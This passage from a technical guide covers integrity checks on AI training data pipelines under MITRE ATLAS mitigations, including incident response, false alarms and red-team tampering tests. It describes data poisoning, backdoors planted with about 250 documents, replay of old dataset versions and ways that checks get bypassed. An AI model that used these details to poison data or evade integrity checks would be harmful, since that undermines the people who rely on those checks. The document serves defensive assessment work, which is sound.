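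For the whole data pipeline, including loading and resizing, the improvement was up to 27 times for images and 10 times for text. Sentry runs the image processing on the GPU too, so hashing explains only part of the improvement. Gan and Ghodsi found that loading could take up to 84% of the pipeline's time, and faster hashing does not reduce loading time. The image dataset is only about 154 MB uncompressed, while the example has 1 TB, so the tests don't show how Sentry would perform when storage is the main limit.

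Sentry also can't complete its dataset sum until every batch has passed through, so in the example the model would already have trained on the altered file. The team would have to hold back the model until the check passed and discard it if the check failed. If the signed record contains only the sum, a mismatch doesn't show which data record changed.

Spoczynski and Melara aim to protect against a stronger attacker, who controls the operating system and the storage. Their protection depends on hardware links that were not yet available, and they acknowledge that current machines can provide neither the hardware evidence nor tamper-proof verification. They also claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That can apply only to data already in the GPU's memory, because moving 100 GB there takes about three seconds at the 32 GB a second they give for the connection.

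A team like the one in the example gains little from either system, since ordinary hashing adds about 0.2% to its training time. GPU hashing makes more sense for a service that loads large models many times a day, or for a system that already sends data directly to the GPU.

### What to do after a mismatch

When a check fails, the quickest fix is to download the file again or record its new hash as the reference value. Either can destroy the evidence, and the second approves the attacker's version. A safer procedure has six steps:

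1. Stop the job, along with any other job that reads the same data.
2. Copy the altered file, the manifests, the step records and the access logs to storage that nobody can change.
3. Rule out harmless causes.
4. Find the last step at which everything still matched.
5. List everything that anyone has built from the altered artifact.
6. Block the attacker's access, then restore the artifact and rebuild or retrain what depended on it.

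Most mismatches will have a harmless cause, and each of the common ones has a fairly clear sign:

| Cause | Typical sign | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial download | The file is shorter than the manifest says | Download it again to another folder and compare the hash |
| Re-compression or conversion | The bytes differ but the records look the same | Compare the records in canonical form |
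| Unrecorded update | Somebody remembers making the change, or the supplier has a new version | Ask the person or supplier directly, then review the change |
| Storage fault | A few scattered bytes differ | Compare with a backup, and check the disk for errors |
| Wrong manifest | Nearly every file fails | Check the dataset version |

Transfer tools can help with partial downloads. AWS DataSync can compare the entire source and destination after a transfer, but users can turn this check off. When a dataset fails verification, Hugging Face tells users that the dataset's author has probably changed the files. That may usually be right, but an attacker who controls the author's account would cause the same error, so the team still needs to confirm the change with the author through another channel.

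Suppose the filter in the example finishes on day 6 with output `c4e1`. That night, an attacker adds the 250 records from example.org to filtered file 417. Labelling starts on day 7 without checking its input, because an engineer has switched the check off. On day 30, the training job compares the signed records before training begins. The labelling step recorded its input as `f20b`, which doesn't match the filter's output, so the job stops.

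The team first saves the evidence. If the storage system deletes access logs after 30 days, the entries from day 6 will disappear on day 36. The team then compares the filter's manifest with the list of files that the labelling step read. Only file 417 differs, and it is 250 MB too large. A partial download would have made it smaller, and conversion would not have added the 250 extra records that the record hashes reveal. Nobody on the team made or approved the change.

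The parsing and filtering records match each other and the raw manifest, so filtering is the last step that matches. The file must have changed after filtering finished on day 6 and before labelling read it on day 7. This leaves about a day of access logs to search.

To list what depends on the altered file, the team searches the signed records for steps that used `f20b` as input, then for steps that used those outputs, and so on until it finds no more. The list includes the labelled and tokenised versions of file 417 and a small trial model that a colleague trained on day 25. If the colleague has used the trial model to label other data, those labels belong on the list too.

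The team changes the stolen password, then restores file 417 from a backup and confirms that its hash matches the filter's manifest. The team can't filter this one file again, because deduplication needs the full dataset. If the filter normally keeps about 800 of each file's 1,000 records, relabelling file 417 at one second per record takes around 13 minutes and costs less than 50 cents. The team then tokenises the file again, the data lead signs the new manifest, and the colleague retrains the trial model.

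The repair is cheap because each step writes one output file for each input file and labels every record separately. If the attacker had altered the labelling script or its container image instead, all 1,000 files would be suspect, and relabelling 800,000 records would take 222 hours and cost about $444.

Stopping the job before training also mattered. If the team had discovered the change on day 45, the finished model would already have learned from the 250 records. Those records are only about 0.03% of the filtered data, but Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could be enough to plant a backdoor, so the team should not assume that the model is safe. It could go back to the last copy of the model saved before the job first read file 417, provided the loader had recorded the order in which it read the files. If the job read the files once in random order, this would save about half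 of the ten days on average.

### False alarms

The engineer in the example switched off the labelling check. Verification probably fails this way more often than through a broken hash function. If harmless changes stop the pipeline once a week and an attacker alters something once in five years, people see about 260 false alarms for each real alarm. They learn to expect a harmless cause and look for the quickest way to restart the job.

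A question on Hugging Face's forum shows how this can happen. A user, sl02, changed how their own dataset was split, and the sizes no longer matched the recorded ones. Downloading the data again didn't help, and sl02 pointed out that the instructions didn't explain how to update the expected values. Someone replied suggesting the setting `ignore_verifications=True`. sl02 had a legitimate change to record, but switching off the check was easier.

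A SHA-256 mismatch always means that the bytes differ from those used to compute the reference value, so a false alarm is a real change that the team failed to record or expect. The team can reduce false alarms by recording changes properly, without weakening the check. Making a spam filter or other probabilistic detector less sensitive also reduces false alarms, but it lets more attacks through.

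The most useful measure is to make updating a reference value easier than bypassing the check. When an engineer proposes a change to a script or dataset, the pipeline can compute the new hashes and add them to the same review, so that one approval covers both. The error message for a mismatch should include the file name, the expected and actual hashes, and a list of who can approve a new value.

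The team can also remove common causes of false alarms. If a file is shorter than expected, the download program can fetch it again before raising an alarm, and keep the bad copy in case someone needs it. If a supplier often re-compresses images without changing them, the team can compare the decoded pixels when a new delivery arrives, much as Sentry hashes images in uncompressed form. The team should then record the exact bytes for all later checks.

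An outage in the checking service should produce a different alert from a mismatch, because it needs a different response. Kubernetes counts requests that a webhook rejected separately from requests that failed because the webhook crashed or timed out. If most refusals come from timeouts, the team should make the webhook more reliable instead of changing its failure policy to `Ignore`.

Some emergencies will still require an exception. Kubernetes' documentation includes an example rule that lets users with a "breakglass" permission bypass a webhook. A safer exception for a data pipeline covers one file with one hash, needs a second person's approval and expires after a day. If the engineer in the example had asked for this kind of exception, the labelling step would still have checked the other 999 files, and somebody else would have looked at the reason for the alarm.

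## Testing the checks and judging whether they suffice

A team can describe every check in its design documents and still run the labelling step with one of them switched off, as the engineer in the example did. An assessor deciding whether AML.M0014 is in place therefore has to test the pipeline as well as read its documents. MITRE ATLAS doesn't define a pass mark for the mitigation, so the assessor must choose one.

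### What evidence to ask for

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies security programmes, has a requirement close to AML.M0014. It tells assessors to look for a policy, a procedure for following it, proof that the checks run (from a sample where possible), measurements of how they perform, and a process for dealing with problems. A team can write the policy and procedure in an afternoon. The rest has to come from the pipeline's own records:

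| Evidence | How to check it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Trace the files that one step opens during a real run, and look for each in the inventory | The step reads a settings file or cache that the inventory omits |
| Manifests | Hash some files on a separate machine and compare | A manifest is newer than the approval it records |
| Expected signers | Ask who each signer is and who can edit the list | The list includes a former employee or a whole email domain |
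| Logs of refused artifacts | Compare the number of checks with the number of jobs started | There are fewer checks than jobs, or no refusals in a year |
| Separate write access | Try to replace a reference value from an account that writes data | The attempt succeeds |

An empty refusal log may mean that the team is very good at recording changes, or that the check never runs. If the check raises one false alarm a week, the log should contain about 50 refusals a year.

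Testing write access deserves the most effort, because an attacker who can replace reference values can defeat the other checks. A list of permissions is weak evidence, since accounts often inherit rights from groups, and some can grant themselves more. The assessor should ask to use the filtering step's account on a test copy and try to overwrite a manifest, delete it, add a key to the list of expected signers and request a signature. All four attempts should fail with a permission error. Somebody should then repeat the overwrite from an authorised account to rule out a mistyped path, which would also produce an error.

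An assessor usually can't do this at an outside labelling company. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) suggests writing audit rights into suppliers' contracts. The team has to arrange these rights before it needs the evidence.

### Tampering with a copy of the pipeline

In July 2026, MITRE ATLAS added mitigation AML.M0035, "AI Red Team". A red team is a group with permission to attack its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. For compromised data, MITRE recommends introducing "controlled untrusted datasets" by the same route as real ones and checking that the organisation's integrity, review and rejection controls work. Similar entries cover untrusted models, software packages and poisoned records. AML.M0035 applies in all six phases of an AI project, while AML.M0014 applies in three.

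MITRE also advises agreeing on limits and stopping conditions beforehand, running destructive tests in isolation, and removing altered data and test accounts afterwards. The team could build a copy of the example pipeline with ten files of 20 records each. The copy needs its own storage and signing keys. If the data lead signed a poisoned test dataset with the real key, the real pipeline might accept it.

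The copy should use the same verification code and rules as the real pipeline, except for keys and storage locations. Otherwise it may have a check that somebody has disabled in the real pipeline. The assessor can confirm that the code and rules match by comparing hashes.

The tester first runs the unaltered copy to the end, since a pipeline that always stops would appear to pass every test. The tester then makes one change at a time and restores the copy after each. A refusal counts as a pass only if it happens at the right point and for the right reason, because a more careful attacker could avoid triggering any other refusal.

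| Test | Expected result | Pass by the wrong route |
|---|---|---|
| Change one label from "cat" to "dog" | Tokenising stops with a hash mismatch that names the file | A format check rejects the file, or only the later check before training detects the change |
| Change the filter's minimum score from 0.5 to 0.499 | Filtering does not start, because the hash of the settings differs | Filtering runs, and an unusual record count stops the next step |
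| Replace a package with a different build of the same version | The installer refuses it, because its hash is not in the lock file | The replacement is broken, or the package server is unreachable |
| Sign the correct manifest with an unapproved key | The pipeline finds a valid signature but refuses the signer | The pipeline reports a damaged signature or a missing certificate |
| Supply an old dataset with its original signature | The pipeline refuses the version | The old certificate has expired, or the parser can't read the old format |

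Changing a label from "cat" to "dog" leaves the file's size the same because the words are the same length. Both should be valid categories in the test data. The tester must edit the file after the labelling step has recorded its output hash, or the reference hash will match the edited file.

Changing the filter threshold to 0.499 will probably let through no extra records in such a small dataset, so neither a record count nor a comparison of outputs is likely to reveal the change. The tester should make the same change separately through the configuration file, an environment variable and the command line. A team that hashes only the configuration file will reject the altered file but miss the changes made through the environment variable and the command line.

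To test the dependency check, the tester can add a harmless comment to a small package, rebuild it and put it on the copy's package server under the old version number. The installer's cache should be empty, or the installer may reuse the original package and the tester will wrongly conclude that the pipeline accepted the altered one. If the container image already includes every package, the tester should alter the image instead and upload it under the approved image's tag. A job that names the image by digest will run the original, which also counts as a pass.

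To test whether the pipeline checks the signing key properly, the tester should use the correct data and sign the dataset manifest with the filter service's key. The pipeline trusts that key for records of filtering but should not trust it for approving a dataset. If the same test also altered the data, the tester might not know whether the pipeline had rejected the data or the signer.

Replaying an old version of the dataset is the hardest of these attacks to detect with hashes. If the team removes poisoned records in version 2, version 1 still has valid hashes and a genuine signature. The pipeline therefore has to check that it received the version it expects.

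The tester should sign both versions with the same current key to rule out an expired certificate as the reason for refusal. The tester should also try to change the expected version from an account that writes data, and this attempt should fail. The same test works for an old lock file that lists a package with a known security flaw.

In AML.M0035, MITRE asks red teams to test "rollback", meaning recovery to a good version after an attack. Testing for replay, in which an attacker brings back an old version, is an addition to the MITRE entries. If an operator can restore any earlier dataset with one command, an attacker with the operator's password can use that command to bring back the poisoned version. Restoring an old dataset should therefore need the same approval as releasing a new one.

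The red team should also plant harmless marked records in a dataset before approval, as MITRE suggests for training data poisoning. Hash comparison should accept this dataset, since nobody changes it after approval. If content screening misses the records, that is a weakness in screening and does not count against AML.M0014. This test makes it harder for a manager to mistake five refusals for protection against poisoning.

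For each test, the team should record where the pipeline stopped, the reason in the log, who received the alert, and whether any later step read the altered artifact. MITRE recommends documenting both successful and unsuccessful attacks, giving each weakness an owner, retesting after the repair, and turning confirmed failures into regression tests, which run automatically whenever the system changes. The example copy has only 200 records, so even a complete run needs little more than three minutes of labelling. The team could run all the tests every night with the real pipeline's current settings, which would have exposed the disabled labelling check by the next morning.

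### Measuring how well the checks work

HITRUST asks organisations to measure their checks but does not set a minimum score. Four measures cover most of what an assessor needs.

Suppose the assessor traces a full run of the example and finds 5,000 data files: 1,000 raw files and 1,000 from each of the four steps. The run also uses 40 other artifacts, including scripts, configuration files, lock files, images and a tokeniser, and reads each of the 5,040 artifacts once. The engineer has switched off the check on the 1,000 files that labelling reads.

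| Measure | Data files | Code, settings and other artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Share covered: artifacts with a reference value ÷ all artifacts found | 5,000 ÷ 5,000 = 100% | 28 ÷ 40 = 70% |
| Share verified at use: reads that follow a successful check ÷ all reads | 4,000 ÷ 5,000 = 80% | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% |
| Time to detection: from the change to the alert | 24 days for a filtered file changed on day 6 | Before the step starts for 24 artifacts, never for 16 |
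| False alarms: refusals with a harmless cause | 3 a month | 1 a month |

The team should report the two groups separately, because data files are so numerous that a combined figure would hide gaps in the other group. If the team combined the columns, it could report that 5,028 of 5,040 artifacts (99.8%) have reference values, but the 12 without them might include the filter's exemption list, which can affect all 1,000,000 records.

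The share verified at use is the more important percentage. Four of the scripts and settings have reference values that no step compares, so they count towards coverage but are unprotected.

Real attacks are rare, so the team has to measure time to detection mainly through tampering tests. Averages are misleading because an undetected change has no detection time. If the team leaves such changes out, its average can improve as its checks get worse. The team should report the longest detection time and the number of undetected changes. In the example, switching the labelling check back on would cut the longest detection time for filtered files from 24 days to about one.

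False alarms may also fall because the team has become better at recording changes or because people are bypassing more checks. The assessor can tell which by looking at the share of artifacts verified at use and the number of exceptions over the same period.

Checks can also pass every test and still miss some artifacts. If they miss one artifact in seven, twenty tests on randomly chosen artifacts would still find nothing wrong about 5% of the time, because (6/7)^20 is roughly 0.05. The five tests above are not random, since they target known weaknesses. They can show that a particular check works, but the trace is needed to see how much of the pipeline has such a check.

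A reasonable pass mark would have three parts:

- The team verifies every script, setting, package and image before use. With only 40 of them, there is little excuse for gaps.
- It verifies every data file before use, or has a written reason for each exception, such as a private disk between parsing and filtering.
- The pipeline refuses all five altered versions for the expected reasons, and no account that writes data can change a reference value.

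The team in the example fails the first two, despite its 99.8%. The assessor should describe AML.M0014 as partly in place and name the 16 unchecked artifacts and the labelling step.

### What official and certification documents require

Several government and industry documents cover the same topics, but they legally bind few organisations. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the advice in *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. In its announcement, the NSA encourages the US Department of Defense, owners of national security systems and defence contractors to adopt the advice, but does not order them to.

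The later guidance on AI supply chains, from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners in seven other countries, came out in October 2025 and was last updated in March 2026. It leaves each organisation to decide which measures to put first.

MITRE's own report on protecting AI systems, *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), is not binding either, and it states that its findings are not an official government position. It matches threats from ATLAS with security controls in a catalogue by NIST, the American standards agency. But federal rules require US agencies to use NIST's catalogue for most of their systems, so a control becomes an obligation when an agency selects it for its security plan.

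HITRUST always adds its requirement to the assessment when an organisation seeks certification and includes the "Security for AI systems" option. A customer can also make the requirement binding on a supplier by demanding the certificate in a contract.

| Document | Integrity of data | Integrity of transformation code |
|---|---|---|
| AML.M0014 | A hash check on all AI artifacts | No separate mention |
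| NSA | Hashes at download, in storage and in transit, with signatures on the original and every revision | General advice to secure pre-processing and training pipelines |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | Hashes or signatures, with quarantine and testing for outside data | Hashes, signatures or provenance for AI software, to detect tampering during retrieval |
| Kressel and colleagues | Controls on access, transmission, monitoring and input | Controls on who can change software and settings, and how |
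| HITRUST | A hash or signature check on downloaded datasets | The same for downloaded packages, but not the team's own scripts |

The NSA's guidance on data is the most demanding. It recommends keeping a signed, append-only history, with a new entry whenever somebody permanently changes a record, even by cropping an image. When a training run opens the database, the team should check the database's certificate, and if the check fails, abort training and audit the whole database. AML.M0014 has no instructions for handling a failed check. A certificate only identifies its owner, so the pipeline also needs to verify signatures on the data itself.

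The NSA also recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision. That signature records who was responsible, but the training job should still require the data lead's signature on the complete version. The NSA recommends quantum-resistant signatures too, which would rule out RSA.

The NSA's suggestion to add clean training data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples now looks doubtful. In later experiments by Souly and colleagues, far more clean text did not weaken the attack, so a team should not rely on dilution to make up for a missing check.

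The Australian Cyber Security Centre, which is clearest about poisoning before approval, warns that hashes and signatures cannot detect changes made before the source published the data. It therefore recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems and scanning it for malicious content before moving it into internal storage. It also points out that a comparison with past results is useless if an attacker has poisoned the reference data. For this reason, the 500 test records that the team in the example sends to a hosted labelling model belong on the inventory.

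Kressel and colleagues give the most detailed guidance on transformation code. They warn that a configuration error in one component can let an attacker poison data, and they list controls for approving changes and restricting who can make them. They also ask assessors to consider each control separately for the environment, the software platform, the models and the data. The filter script belongs to the platform and its records belong to the data, so evidence about one is not enough to judge the other.

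Their entry for data poisoning lists controls such as network boundaries, protection in transit and input validation, but omits SI-7, the NIST control that calls for tools to detect unauthorised changes to software and information. SI-7 appears in the same table under disclosure of sensitive information. An assessor who plans interviews from the poisoning entry alone could forget to ask whether anyone hashes the stored files.

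The HITRUST requirement is narrower than AML.M0014 because it covers only downloaded items. It also accepts "hashes and/or digital signatures", so a team could pass with unsigned hashes that an attacker can replace. An organisation may inherit the whole result from its AI provider, whose checks on its own models would not cover a filter script that the team wrote. An assessor who receives a HITRUST certificate therefore still needs to run the threshold test.
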